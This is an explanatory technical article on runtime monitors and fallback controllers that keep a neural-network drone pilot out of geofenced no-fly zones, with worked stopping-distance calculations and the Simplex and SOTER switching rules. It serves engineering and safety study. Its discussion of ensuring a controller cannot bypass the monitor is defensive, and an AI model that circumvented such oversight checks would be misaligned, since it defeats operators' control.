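# Rule-Checking Safety Monitors Around Neural Controllers: Keeping a Learned Drone Pilot out of No-Fly Zones

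## What the wrapper does and why a neural controller needs one

A neural controller is a trained neural network that turns sensor readings into flight commands. These networks can fly drones well, but engineers can seldom prove that a network will never steer one into a forbidden area. Engineers therefore often place a second, much smaller program, called a runtime monitor, between the network and the motors. The monitor checks each command against stated rules during flight. When a command is about to break a rule, a mechanism attached to the monitor blocks, changes or replaces it. The monitor and mechanism together form a wrapper, and aviation engineers call this kind of design runtime assurance. A typical rule concerns a geofence, which is a boundary in map coordinates. A no-fly zone is a geofence that the drone must stay outside.

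### A wrapper around a human pilot

Fighter jets have carried a wrapper since 2014, with a human pilot as the unproved controller. On 5 May 2016 (the date is from Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fruits of Labor*), a student pilot passed out in an F-16 over Arizona while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) reports that the turn became a dive, and the jet fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A recorded voice in the cockpit warned of the altitude and then ordered a pull-up, while the instructor, watching from another aircraft, shouted over the radio for the student to recover. At about the third call, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the wings level and pulled the nose up, recovering the jet less than 3,000 feet above the ground. According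 to Shapiro's *Point of Recovery*, the instructor could not tell at first whether the student or the software had done it, but the cockpit display recording showed that it was the software.

Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* adds that the pilot regained consciousness during the manoeuvre and pulled harder, which raises the question of whether the pilot or the system prevented the crash. In two similar blackouts over Nevada in 2020, the pilots helped, but too late to have avoided the ground by themselves, the Air Force Safety Center told Popular Science (*Two fighter pilots passed out over Nevada last year*).

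The system uses the aircraft's navigation data, a model of its performance and a digital terrain map to keep projecting the path the jet would follow if the recovery began now. Once that path, with a safety margin, touches the terrain, the software rolls the jet to wings level, pulls up at 5 g and then hands control back. It deliberately waits this long to avoid nuisance recoveries. Hobbs and colleagues report a 1995 study in which pilots dived at the ground and pulled out when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, the engineers derived a threshold of 1.5 seconds, and a recovery that starts with less time than that to spare does not count as a nuisance. The designers ranked "do no harm" first among their requirements, "do not interfere" second and "prevent collisions" third. This order makes sense because pilots can switch the system off, and one of them said that a single false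 pull-up would probably make pilots do so.

Castrejon's *AFRL researcher impacts community with runtime assurance* gives the latest official Air Force total as 13 lives and 12 aircraft saved. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® AI and Autonomy*, a page with news from March 2026, gives the same figures and identifies the aircraft as F-16s. Higher totals include F-22s. The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Credits AGCAS For Saving F-22s And Their Pilots* (2022) reports that the Air Force Safety Center also credits the system with saving three F-22s, in 2016, 2020 and 2021. Lockheed Martin accepts only the 2020 case, according to EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’*. In the 2016 case, the pilot heard the warning and recovered the aircraft without any automatic manoeuvre, so the total depends partly on whether a warning counts as a save.

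A count of saves doesn't give a success rate, because it omits the times the system should have acted and did not. The test programme helps somewhat, since Shapiro reports 1,670 automatic pull-ups over 103 flights without a failure. The US Navy has since tested a similar system for its older F/A-18 Hornets. *Test Squadrons Prove ATAWS Ready for Legacy Hornet Fleet* (Briggs, 2026) reports that it completed 177 test points with only minor anomalies and was due to reach the fleet in 2026.

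### Why testing and training penalties fall short

A neural network that pilots a drone receives a list of numbers many times a second: position, velocity, tilt, rates of rotation, the location of the next waypoint, and sometimes a camera image. It passes them through layers of weighted sums and simple nonlinear functions and outputs a much shorter list, such as a thrust for each rotor or a desired velocity that conventional software converts into rotor speeds. The weights come from training. In reinforcement learning, a common method, the network flies in a simulator, a formula scores each flight, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to raise the average score. The weights contain no line that reads "stay out of this area" for an engineer to check.

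One way to test a neural controller is to fly it for many hours and count violations. The rarer violations have to be, the more hours this takes. Hobbs and colleagues note that commercial aviation limits the most serious failures to about one in a billion flight hours. To be 95% confident that a constant failure rate is below that limit, a tester needs about three billion hours without a failure, which would take a thousand drones flying day and night about 340 years. Few drones have to meet the airliner standard, and a limit of one failure in ten thousand hours would require a feasible 30,000 hours without a failure. But those hours count only if they resemble the conditions of later use, and only for one set of weights, so testing has to start again whenever the network is retrained.

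Good scores from testing the network on its own are even weaker evidence. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that a model can do very well on a benchmark while the complete system exceeds its permitted limits, because information gets lost or distorted between sensor, network and motor.

Another idea is to put the rule into the training itself and subtract a large penalty from the score whenever the drone enters the forbidden area. This usually makes violations rarer. It does not rule them out, and the reason lies in what the training maximises, which is an average:

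average score = mission reward − penalty × probability of a violation

Suppose that flying close to the boundary shortens the route and earns one extra point per flight, but once in 10,000 flights a gust pushes the drone across. If the penalty for crossing is 1,000 points, the average penalty is only 0.1 points per flight, so training that works perfectly will produce a network that takes the shortcut. A penalty of 100,000 points makes this shortcut a net loss, but one that fails once in a million flights would still raise the score. For any finite penalty, the best-scoring network takes every shortcut whose probability of a violation is smaller than the gain divided by the penalty. A designer can keep raising the penalty, but the best-scoring drone may then be one that hardly flies.

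That is the favourable case, in which training finds the best-scoring network and the simulator is accurate. In practice, the algorithm learns only from flights that occur in training. If a certain combination of wind and approach angle leads to a violation once in ten million flights, a training run of one million flights will miss it about nine times out of ten, and the penalty for that violation will then have no effect on the network's weights.

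Another option is to prove that the network itself obeys the rule. Hobbs and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have built tools for this, but say such networks are often too complex for rigorous guarantees. Zheng and colleagues, writing five years later about much larger networks, still find severe scaling problems. They also say it is difficult to specify what a large network with an open-ended task is supposed to do.

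### One control cycle

A wrapper puts the rule outside the network, in code that an engineer can read. Suppose a drone is flying at 15 m/s straight towards the edge of a no-fly zone, and its software runs 50 cycles a second. The drone travels 30 centimetres during each cycle, which goes as follows.

1. The sensors deliver their readings: a satellite position, accelerations and rotation rates, air pressure as a measure of height.
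2. A conventional program, the estimator, combines these readings with its previous result into a state estimate. Here the important entries are the distance to the boundary and the speed towards it.
3. The network computes its command from the state estimate, from the raw readings or from both. Say the command is to hold 15 m/s.
4. The monitor takes the state estimate and the command, computes where the drone would be at the end of the cycle, and checks whether it could still avoid the zone from there.
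5. If it could, the wrapper passes the command on unchanged. If it could not, the wrapper sends something else, and this is an intervention.
6. The motors carry out whatever command reaches them, the drone moves, and the sensors deliver new readings.

For most of a flight, step 5 does nothing, and the network flies the drone as if the wrapper were absent. As the drone nears the boundary, "hold 15 m/s" eventually fails the check for the first time, and in that cycle the motors receive a different command.

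Wrappers differ in what they send when they override the network's command. Auto GCAS switches to a fallback controller, a simple program that engineers have checked thoroughly and that performs one manoeuvre. For the drone, this could be full braking. Other designs look for the permitted command closest to the network's own, often using a barrier function, a number computed from the state that must not fall too fast. Hobbs and colleagues describe both kinds of wrapper as a function that takes a state and a desired command and returns an actual command. The function has to keep the system within its limits and, as far as those limits allow, stay close to the desired command.

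Step 4 checks where the drone is heading because a monitor that compared only its current position with the map would not detect a problem until the drone was at the boundary, still moving at 15 m/s.

### Why the network can stay unknown

None of these six steps uses the network's weights. The monitor checks a command the same way however it was produced. This makes a proof possible, and the proof is short enough to give in full.

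Call a state safe if the fallback controller can keep the drone out of the zone forever from there. Suppose the drone starts a cycle in a safe state. The wrapper lets the network's command through if it leads to another safe state, and otherwise sends the fallback command, which leads to a safe state by definition. Either way the drone ends the cycle in a safe state, and the same reasoning applies to every later cycle. So a drone that takes off in a safe state stays out of the zone. The argument covers every command the network could emit, including random numbers.

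Retraining the network changes its commands, but the proof still holds because it already covers all possible commands. Hobbs and colleagues also conclude that verification gets no harder as the controller grows more complex, and that engineers need not repeat it when the controller changes. Mark Mote, the second author, told Castrejon that "we have to know nothing about what's actually at the core". The proof carries over only if the rest of the system stays the same. A heavier battery or weaker motors change how the drone brakes, so the definition of a safe state has to change too. The network must also have no route to the motors that bypasses the monitor, and it must not slow the monitor down by using its computing time.

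Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested the claim in flight in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*. They installed a wrapper on a modified F-16 and had test pilots deliberately try to break its limits on g-load, altitude and position. The limits held in all fourteen test scenarios, over five flights. Fourteen scenarios provide almost no information about rare failures, but a pilot who is trying to cause a violation is a harder test than most networks would be, and the wrapper had no model of what the pilot would do. According to the magazine Aerospace America, a project that began in 2025 connects the same wrapper to an AI pilot, so far in simulation.

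The quality of the network still matters. If a badly trained network heads for the no-fly zone on every flight, the wrapper will keep the drone out, but its repeated interventions will also keep the drone from reaching its destination. Training penalties help by making interventions rare. Hobbs and colleagues likewise warn against treating a wrapper as a substitute for some confidence in the controller.

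### Where the design comes from

Wrappers were meant from the start to let a controller change without a new proof. In the 1990s Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University wanted to replace the software of industrial control systems while the systems were running, without having to trust the new version. They developed the Simplex architecture, in which a simple, well-understood controller stays on standby next to the new, complex one. Decision logic switches to the simple controller before the system reaches a state that controller could not handle. Sha published a later account, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, in 2001.

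Aviation adopted the design under the name runtime assurance. A 2014 poster by Barron Associates, an engineering firm that worked on an Air Force research contract, describes a design based on Simplex but with several fallback controllers instead of one. Its diagram shows an uncertified "advanced controller" next to a certified monitor and a certified fallback, and labels the combination "fully certified". Auto GCAS originated separately in the 1980s, before Simplex, but it has the same parts, and Hobbs and colleagues class it as a Simplex design.

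Machine learning researchers came to the idea through their work on training. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, published in 2018 by Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues, describes a wrapper called a shield, which a program computes from a logical rule and a simplified model of the system. The shield can be in place while the network is learning. Zheng and colleagues now propose a Simplex layer for systems that contain foundation models, the very large networks behind today's chatbots and image recognition.

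Anyone who builds or judges such a wrapper needs to know what it guarantees, under which assumptions, and what its rules don't cover. Auto GCAS, for example, is designed to keep a flyable aircraft from hitting the ground. It depends on correct navigation data, a correct terrain map and working flight controls. The requirements that Hobbs and colleagues list keep it inactive when a supporting subsystem has failed, and during landing and aerial refuelling. Its rules don't cover collisions with other aircraft, for which the Air Force developed a separate system. The drone's wrapper has only one rule, about a no-fly zone, so it would not stop the network from flying into a crane on the permitted side of the boundary.

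## Turning a no-fly zone into a condition the monitor can check

A drone's operator usually receives a no-fly zone as a list of corner points in latitude and longitude, with a height limit and sometimes the hours when it applies. The monitor needs a formula that takes the state estimate and returns a number, positive when the drone obeys the rule and negative when it doesn't. The formula must account for stopping distance as well as distance to the zone, because a drone flying at 15 m/s can be outside the zone but too close to stop before entering it.

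### From corner points to a distance

The program first converts degrees into metres. A degree of latitude is about 111 km everywhere, and a degree of longitude is that length times the cosine of the latitude. For a zone a few kilometres across, multiplying by these two lengths gives east and north coordinates on a flat map.

Take a straight boundary first. Let q be any point on it, and let n be an arrow of length one at right angles to it, pointing away from the zone. For a drone at position p, the signed distance is

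d = (p − q) · n

The dot means multiplying the two east components, multiplying the two north components and adding the results. If q is (100, 50), n is (−0.8, 0.6) and the drone is at (40, 30), then p − q is (−60, −20) and d = 48 − 12 = 36 m. The value of d is zero on the boundary and negative inside the zone, where its absolute value is how far the drone is past the boundary.

Most real zones are polygons. The program finds the point on each edge nearest to the drone, which may be an endpoint, and keeps the smallest of the resulting distances. To determine the distance's sign, it draws a ray from the drone in any direction and counts the edges the ray crosses. An odd count means that the drone is inside, even if the polygon has notches. *PCARNN–DCBF* (Yu and Scheidegger, 2025) uses this calculation for cars that have to stay inside an area, so its distance is positive inside the polygon.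 For a no-fly zone, the sign must be flipped, or the wrapper will keep the drone inside the forbidden area.

### Heights, several zones and opening times

Most drone zones also have a top. The FAA (2026), the US aviation regulator, has proposed a new class of zones with defined horizontal and vertical limits, and according to sUAS News' *No-Fly Zones for Drones* (2026) they would generally reach from the ground to 400 feet, or 122 m. A drone obeys such a rule if it is outside the outline or above the top. Either is enough, so the monitor takes the larger of two numbers:

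d = max(distance to the outline, height − top)

A drone 40 m inside the outline at a height of 130 m has a margin of max(−40, 8) = 8 m, so it is legal.

To check a height limit, the monitor must know whether it is measured from sea level or from the ground. iTeh Standards' *Aerospace series* reproduces a December 2020 draft of the European standard for geo-awareness, the function that warns a drone pilot of nearby zones. The draft has each zone specify which reference its limits use. The final version appeared in March 2026. For limits measured from the ground, the monitor also needs a terrain map. The drone's height reading is uncertain too. Guidance from the Swiss aviation office, FOCA's *How to apply for an operational authorization based on SORA*, allows 1 m of error for a height from air pressure and 4 m for one from satellites.

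When there are several zones, the drone has to be outside all of them, so the monitor computes the distance to each and keeps the minimum. If the zones are 60, 22 and 140 m away, the minimum is 22 m. If the drone is inside any zone, the minimum is negative.

The minimum has kinks, at places where the nearest zone changes from one to another. Some wrappers need a smooth function, because they calculate how fast it changes. In 2022 Llanes, Abate and Coogan, in *Safety from Fast, In-the-Loop Reachability with Application to UAVs*, had to smooth a minimum over predicted states, and their formula works for zones too:

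smooth minimum = −(1/p) · log(e^(−p·d₁) + e^(−p·d₂) + …)

A larger p brings the result closer to the true minimum. The result never exceeds that minimum, so any error is on the cautious side. For p = 1 and two zones that are both 22 m away, the result is 21.3 m.

Opening times take more care. The monitor can leave a closed zone out of the minimum, but a drone that is 300 m inside when the zone opens then breaks the rule without having moved. At 15 m/s it needs 20 seconds to get out, plus the time to turn around. So for a zone that opens in t seconds, the monitor has to check roughly that

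d + v · t ≥ 0

where d is negative inside the outline and v is the speed at which the drone can leave. The clock thereby becomes part of the state. The draft that iTeh Standards reproduces handles this with alerts. The system should warn the pilot early enough to leave or land before the zone opens, and the draft recommends an earlier notice, either ten minutes ahead or at five times the lead time of the main alert. A neural controller has no pilot to warn, so its wrapper has to act on that lead time itself.

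### Where the zone data comes from

Aviation authorities publish most zones, and their formats are only slowly becoming uniform. EU law obliges member states to publish drone zones, with their periods of validity, in a common digital format. The current specification is *Technical Specification for Geographical Zones and U-Space data provision and exchange* (2024), from the European aviation standards body EUROCAE. Ireland offers its zones as a single downloadable file, but the Irish Aviation Authority, in *UAS Geographical Zones*, labels the file "reference only, not to be used for navigation" and tells operators to check the published notices before each flight as well. The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, has a demonstration map in the common format, but it covers only two countries so far and carries a warning not to plan flights with it. The British regulator also provides a file,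 which contains the permanent restrictions according to CAA's *GM1 Article 15 Operational Conditions for UAS Geographical Zones*, so operators have to find the temporary ones elsewhere.

Under the FAA's proposal, a special zone around a sensitive site would last five years, and the agency would normally take public comments for at least 30 days before creating it. Other zones take effect with little notice. On 16 October 2026, three US departments announced a drone restriction along the Mexican border, one nautical mile deep and 400 feet high, that took effect the same day, according to *DOT, DoW, DHS Join Forces to Protect Southern Border Airspace* (2026). In Switzerland, FOCA tells drone operators to check a daily airspace bulletin.

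Zones can also disappear from the data by accident. Diservations' *Disney World's No-Fly Zone Gets a Minor Update* (2026) reports that the zone briefly disappeared from the FAA website in November 2026, before the agency issued a new notice with the same boundaries. An operator who downloaded the list during that gap would have had a map without the zone. A sensible precaution is to keep any zone that disappears between two downloads until a person confirms the change, though this doesn't help with zones that were never in the data.

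Loading fresh data before every flight is therefore the minimum. In their 2020 draft, the European drafters assumed that zone data needs no update during a flight. A later draft, summarised in GlobalSpec's *Aerospace series Unmanned Aircraft Systems — Part 003* (2023), contains the same assumption. It is usually harmless for a 20-minute flight but weaker for a drone that stays up all day. It also does not cover geofences that software creates during the flight, such as spheres around other drones, which *A New Approach to Complex Dynamic Geofencing for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2021) calls dynamic geofences.

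Which zones a drone must avoid also depends on who is flying it. The FAA would let certain approved operations cross an ordinary zone if they broadcast their identity, notify the facility and cross in the shortest practicable time. In the European draft, a pilot can declare a permit to enter a zone, which switches off the alarm for that zone for the rest of the flight, and the system logs the declaration. Such a declaration removes that zone's term from the minimum the wrapper computes, so the network must not be able to make one.

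A large number of zones is manageable because the monitor needs to check only those within the drone's range. The FAA's cost estimate uses a scenario of more than 9,000 facilities with zones, but a drone that flies for half an hour at 15 m/s covers at most 27 km, so its software can discard all zones farther away before take-off.

### Why "not in the zone now" is too weak

When the combined distance is positive, the drone is not currently breaking any rule. Hobbs and colleagues call the set of these states the constraint set. It includes states in which a violation is already inevitable, such as when a drone is one metre from the boundary and approaching it at 15 m/s.

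The monitor therefore has to check whether the drone's state is in a smaller set, the safe set, which contains only the states from which the drone can still stay out of the zone forever. Engineers establish this using forward invariance. A set of states is forward invariant if the controlled system, once inside, never leaves. If a set lies within the constraint set and is forward invariant under some controller whose commands the motors can carry out, every state in it is safe.

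Whether a set is forward invariant depends on both the drone and its controller. A drone has a larger safe set if its fallback controller can brake and swerve than if it can only brake, and stronger motors also enlarge the set. The largest set that any permitted controller could keep invariant is the viability kernel. A wrapper with one simple fallback manoeuvre usually uses a smaller set, which gives up some usable airspace but makes the condition easier to prove.

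A check of the current position can also miss a violation because it happens only at intervals. Under the European draft, geo-awareness systems should handle zones with corners as sharp as 10 degrees. If the software checks the position every 0.1 seconds, a drone at 15 m/s moves 1.5 m between checks. A 10-degree corner is narrower than that for the last 8.6 m before its tip, so a drone could cross it there without any check finding it inside.

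### The stopping condition

Let the drone fly straight at the boundary with speed v, and let the fallback controller brake at a constant rate a. The drone stops after v/a seconds. Its average speed over that time is v/2, so it covers v²/2a. It can stop outside the zone if

d ≥ v² / 2a

Moving everything to one side gives a single number for the monitor to compute:

h = d − v² / 2a

This h is zero or more inside the safe set and negative outside, so it is a barrier function. If the drone is hovering or moving away from the boundary, the second term is zero and h equals d. Hobbs and colleagues derive the same condition for a spacecraft approaching an object.

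The set of states with h ≥ 0 is forward invariant under full braking. As the drone brakes, the distance d shrinks at v metres per second. The speed falls at rate a, so the term v²/2a shrinks at (v/a) · a = v, the same rate as d. Their difference, h, therefore stays constant. When the drone stops, d equals h and so is not negative.

The drone in the running example brakes at 5 m/s², so from 15 m/s it needs 225/10 = 22.5 m to stop. From 30 m/s it would need 90 m, four times as much. Solving the condition for speed gives the highest permitted speed at distance d from the boundary, √(2ad). At 10 m from the boundary, the drone may approach at up to 10 m/s.

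A multicopter brakes by tilting backwards. If it holds its height at a tilt angle θ, the horizontal part of the rotors' thrust slows it at g · tan θ, where g is 9.81 m/s². Braking at 5 m/s² therefore requires a tilt of 27 degrees. FOCA's stopping formula uses g · tan θ for a and allows tilts of up to 45 degrees for drones whose thrust is at least twice their weight.

Some monitors use a time limit instead. *Type-safe Monitoring of Parameterized Streams* (2026) contains an example specification for an aircraft that must stay inside a four-cornered area. Its inputs include the aircraft's speed and the accuracy of its position, and its constants include a minimum time of 5.0, presumably in seconds. The distance an aircraft covers in a fixed time grows in proportion to its speed, but its stopping distance grows with the square of its speed. An aircraft that brakes at 5 m/s² needs 22.5 m to stop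 from 15 m/s, and a five-second limit gives it 75 m. From 60 m/s it needs 360 m, but the limit gives it only 300 m, so the warning comes too late.

### What delay, error and wind add

The figure of 22.5 m assumes that braking starts the instant the monitor detects the problem, but in practice there is a delay. The drone's control software runs 50 cycles a second, but suppose the full boundary check, with all its polygons, runs only every fifth cycle, or every 0.1 seconds. If the drone crosses the limit just after a check, about 0.1 seconds pass before the next one starts, and that check can take up to another 0.1 seconds to finish. The motors and the tilting of the airframe add 0.2 seconds, for a worst-case delay of 0.4 seconds.

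The network is still flying the drone during this time. The safety argument covers any command the network could emit, so the calculation has to assume the worst one, which is full acceleration towards the zone, also 5 m/s² here. In 0.4 seconds the drone covers 15 × 0.4 + ½ × 5 × 0.4² = 6.4 m, and its speed rises to 17 m/s. Braking from 17 m/s takes 289/10 = 28.9 m. The acceleration adds only 0.4 m during the delay, but it lengthens the braking distance by 6.4 m.

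The estimated position may also be wrong. Adding 3 m for this, FOCA's figure for satellite positioning, brings the total to 38.3 m, although satellite errors can be far larger when something has gone wrong. If a tailwind reduces the braking to 4 m/s², the braking distance becomes 289/8 = 36.1 m and the total becomes 45.5 m.

| Assumptions | Before braking | Braking | Position error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
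| Immediate braking at 5 m/s² | 0 m | 22.5 m | 0 m | 22.5 m |
| 0.4 s delay at constant speed | 6.0 m | 22.5 m | 0 m | 28.5 m |
| Network accelerates during the delay | 6.4 m | 28.9 m | 0 m | 35.3 m |
| Position may be 3 m wrong | 6.4 m | 28.9 m | 3 m | 38.3 m |
| Wind reduces braking to 4 m/s² | 6.4 m | 36.1 m | 3 m | 45.5 m |

With τ for the delay, b for the network's greatest acceleration, a for the weakest braking and e for the position error, the whole condition is

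d ≥ vτ + ½bτ² + (v + bτ)² / 2a + e

A monitor that uses only v²/2a would let the drone fly on until it was 22.5 m from the zone. Under the last row's assumptions, the drone would end up 23 m inside it.

The margins keep the drone out of some airspace it is allowed to use. On a calm day, with an exact position and a network that holds its speed, a drone that starts the sequence at 45.5 m stops 17 m short of the boundary. Even a hovering drone has to stay 3.9 m away, because the network might accelerate towards the zone at any time. One easy way to recover some of this distance is to set a speed limit in the conventional software between the network and the motors. If the drone can't exceed 15 m/s, the 38.3 m in the fourth row falls to 31.5 m. FOCA similarly accepts a flight mode's top speed in its calculation only if the mode is hard-coded.

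For comparison, FOCA's formula for the width of the buffer that an operator must leave around the planned flight area adds 3 m for satellite error, 3 m for imperfect position holding, 1 m for map error, one second of flight for a human's reaction, and the stopping distance. For a multicopter at 10 m/s, FOCA's result is 22.1 m. At 15 m/s with 5 m/s² of braking, the same sum is 7 + 15 + 22.5 = 44.5 m. This is close to the 45.5 m above only by coincidence, because FOCA's formula includes more time for the reaction and nothing for the network accelerating the drone or for weakened brakes. FOCA also gives a rule of thumb of ten seconds at cruise speed, which would be 150 m here.

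Designers often draw the result as layers around the zone. *A New Approach to Complex Dynamic Geofencing for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* illustrates Safeguard, a geofencing system that surrounds the no-fly zone with a termination area and a warning area. The operator has to add such layers because the legal boundary includes no room for braking. According to sUAS News, the proposed US zones must lie entirely within the facility's property. For the example drone, the inner layer would have to be 45.5 m wide at 15 m/s and could shrink to 3.9 m at a standstill.

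The required distance also depends on the drone's direction. If the drone flies parallel to the boundary, the network can turn it only slightly in 0.4 seconds, and about 7 m is enough under the same assumptions. A monitor that requires 45.5 m in every direction is safe and simple, but it would forbid a flight down the middle of a corridor 80 m wide. A better monitor computes the braking path from the drone's velocity and measures the distance from that path to every zone.

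### Finding the safe set in advance

The stopping condition defines a safe set computed before the flight. This set was easy to find because the problem has just two variables, distance and speed. A common model of a multicopter has twelve, three each for position, velocity, orientation (tilt and heading), and rates of rotation. The drone must tilt before it can brake at full strength, and how long this takes depends on its current tilt and rotation.

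Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is a general method for such cases, named after the equation that the computer solves approximately. It lays a grid over all the state variables and computes a value V for each grid point, the smallest distance to the zone that the drone will ever have if it flies as well as possible from there. The computer starts by setting V to the present distance d. Then it goes through the grid again and again, replacing each value by

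V(state) = min( d(state), best V reachable in one time step )

where "best" means the highest value over all commands the motors can carry out. Bad news spreads backwards through the grid. A state just outside the zone at high speed gets a negative value in the first pass, because every command leads into the zone, and in later passes so do the states that lead to it. When the values stop changing, the states with V ≥ 0 are the safe set. To allow for wind, the computer takes the worst gust at each step before choosing the best command. For the straight boundary without delay or wind, the method reproduces V = d − v²/2a, up to the error of the grid.

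The method finds the largest possible safe set, even for complicated dynamics, but its grid grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 100 points per variable, two variables need 10,000 grid points, which a laptop can process quickly. Six variables need 10¹² points, which take up four terabytes at four bytes each. Twelve variables need 10²⁴ points, more than any computer can store. Engineers therefore use the method on simplified models with a few variables, and must then allow for whatever the simplification left out.

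Hobbs and colleagues list other ways to find safe sets in advance, and note that these methods generally scale badly and may find a set much smaller than the largest safe one. In one of their examples, the position and velocity of a weight on a damped spring must both stay between −1 and 1. The safe set they construct is an ellipse inside the square of allowed values, covering about 69% of its area. Some of the remaining 31% is unsafe, and some is safe but can't be shown to be safe with their formula.

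### Finding it in flight

The alternative is to check only the drone's current state each time, without computing any set. The monitor uses a model of the drone to simulate the fallback manoeuvre from that state. It accepts the state if the simulated path stays outside every zone and ends in a set of states that engineers already know to be safe, which Hobbs and colleagues call a backup set.

A few seconds of simulation are enough if the path stays outside all zones and ends in a hover, because a multicopter can then hold its position until its battery runs low and it has to land. If the simulation stopped after three seconds with the drone still moving, the drone could enter a zone in the fourth. In the example, the simulation covers 0.4 seconds of delay and 4.25 seconds of braking from 17 m/s at 4 m/s². At 0.05 seconds per step, that takes 93 steps with a distance calculation in each, which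 even a small processor can manage.

Those steps leave gaps, as the 10-degree corner did. Hobbs and colleagues point out that checking a list of points doesn't strictly prove that the path between them is safe, and suggest finer steps or a slightly stricter limit. Here the drone moves at most 17 × 0.05 = 0.85 m between consecutive points, so every part of the path is within 0.43 m of a checked point. A stricter limit that requires every point to be at least 0.43 m from the zone therefore keeps the whole path outside it.

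A new zone or a heavier battery requires only a new entry in the simulation, whereas a grid computed in advance might have to be recomputed. But the check is only as good as the prediction, and predictions get worse as they get longer. Engineers can also combine the two approaches by finding a modest safe set in advance and running the simulation only until the drone reaches that set, which is quicker than simulating until the drone stops. In the spring example, simulating forward to the ellipse shows that some states outside it are also safe.

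A single simulation also assumes one particular wind. Llanes and colleagues replace the single path with a box that contains every state the vehicle could be in, given limits on the disturbances. They track the smallest and largest possible value of each variable, which takes one simulation with twice as many variables. A state passes if the entire box fits inside the known safe set at some moment within the prediction period. If the drone in the example could brake at anywhere from 4 to 5 m/s², the box would end up spanning 28.9 to 36.1 m from where braking begins, and the monitor would have to use the larger distance. Boxes include combinations of values that can't occur together, so the method sometimes rejects safe states.

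Simulation in flight is fast enough, however. Llanes and colleagues ran it on small computers aboard two multicopters, using a deliberately unsafe controller that sent both to the same spot. The wrapper kept them apart. Computing the box took less than five milliseconds, and the whole check ran 100 times a second. The model of the two drones had eight variables in total, so a grid with 100 points for each would have had 10¹⁶ entries. Simulation in flight looks like the better default for a changing set of zones and a multicopter that can stop, although two small drones in a vertical plane are an easy case.

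### Aircraft that cannot stop

A fixed-wing aircraft, such as the F-16 whose position limits test pilots tried to break, falls if it flies too slowly, so it can't end in a hover. It needs a safe end state that keeps it moving, usually a loiter circle, which it can repeat as long as the fuel lasts. Hobbs and colleagues treat both loiter circles and safe orbits for spacecraft as backup sets.

The stopping distance then gives way to a turning radius. An aircraft that banks at an angle φ and holds its height accelerates sideways at g · tan φ, and a circle of radius r at speed v requires a sideways acceleration of v²/r. Setting the two equal gives

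r = v² / (g · tan φ)

An aircraft that starts its turn while flying straight at the boundary gets closer by exactly r before it is parallel to the boundary, and the rest of the circle takes it no nearer. FOCA uses this formula with a bank of at most 30 degrees. At 15 m/s the radius is 39.7 m, compared with the 22.5 m the multicopter needs to stop. At 30 m/s the radius is 159 m, and allowing for reaction time and errors brings FOCA's buffer to 195.9 m. The British regulator, the CAA, also says that turn radius may partly determine a fixed-wing aircraft's buffer.

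Wind complicates circling more than hovering. An aircraft holding a constant bank flies circles relative to the air, so it drifts with the wind. At 15 m/s, one circle takes 16.6 seconds, and in that time a 5 m/s wind carries the aircraft 83 m, possibly into the no-fly zone. To circle a fixed point on the ground, the aircraft has to vary its bank. It needs the steepest bank when flying directly downwind, where its ground speed is 20 m/s. If the bank is limited to 30 degrees, the circle's radius must be at least 71 m.

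A circle also needs room to the side, which is a problem when zones are combined. Suppose the aircraft, in still air, enters a 70 m wide gap between two zones, and a third zone closes the far end. It can still avoid any one of the three by turning away from it, but it can't avoid all of them, because reversing direction at this speed and bank takes a width of 79 m. Taking the minimum over several zones gives the correct constraint set, but combining the three zones' safe sets the same way would wrongly classify this aircraft as safe, so the monitor has to find a single manoeuvre that clears every zone.

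## Switching to a fallback controller

A switching design consists of the neural controller, the fallback controller and a decision module, which combines the runtime monitor with a switch. Both controllers keep computing commands. At fixed intervals, the decision module chooses one controller and passes its command to the motors unchanged.

### The two-period rule

Desai, Ghosh and colleagues (2018) built such a design into *SOTER*, a framework for programming robots. While the network is in control, the decision module computes every state the drone could reach within the next two check periods, under any commands the motors can carry out. If any of those states lies outside the safe region, the fallback takes over. This region is a set of safe states that the drone never leaves while the fallback is in control.

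In the running example, the required distance at 15 m/s is 38.3 m, which includes an allowance for a 0.4-second delay. Two check periods make up half of that delay, so the decision module hands over at the first check that finds the drone closer than 38.3 m. The drone moves 1.5 m between checks, so the handover happens when it is between 36.8 and 38.3 m away.

Looking only one period ahead would give a handover distance of 35.0 m. A check that found the drone at 35.1 m would then leave the network in control, and the next check, 0.1 seconds later, would trigger the handover. But the fallback is a separate program with its own schedule, and it may not run for another 0.1 seconds. If the network accelerates towards the zone all this time, the drone needed 38.3 m at the first check but had only 35.1 m, so it can end up 3.2 m inside the zone. The handover distance therefore has to allow for two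 periods, one for the wait until the next check and one for the wait until the fallback runs.

Because the rule allows for every possible command, the fallback takes over, for example, at 38 m and 15 m/s even if the network has just started braking by itself.

### Handing control back

The fallback may fly the drone anywhere in the safe region, but the network may fly it in only part of that region. If the decision module returned control at the edge of the safe region, the network could fly the drone out before the next check. SOTER therefore returns control to the network only in a smaller inner region, from which no command can take the drone out of the safe region within two periods.

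Desai and colleagues use this to prove that the drone never leaves the safe region. Each check has four possible outcomes. If the fallback keeps control, the drone stays in the region because the fallback never leaves it. If the fallback hands control back to the network, the inner region guarantees two safe periods, and the next check comes after one. If the network keeps control, the drone has just passed the two-period test, so at least one safe period will remain at the next check. If the network loses control, the drone passed the test one period ago, so one safe period remains, during which the fallback runs at least once. The proof holds only if each program runs on time.

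The inner region can be much smaller than the largest the proof allows. Under SOTER's battery rule, for example, a landing program takes over when two periods of maximum use would leave too little charge to land. The normal flight plan resumes only when the battery is more than 85% full. For obstacle avoidance, however, Desai and colleagues chose the largest inner region the proof allows, so the network gets control back as soon as the two-period test would let it keep control.

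### Saves and crashes in simulation

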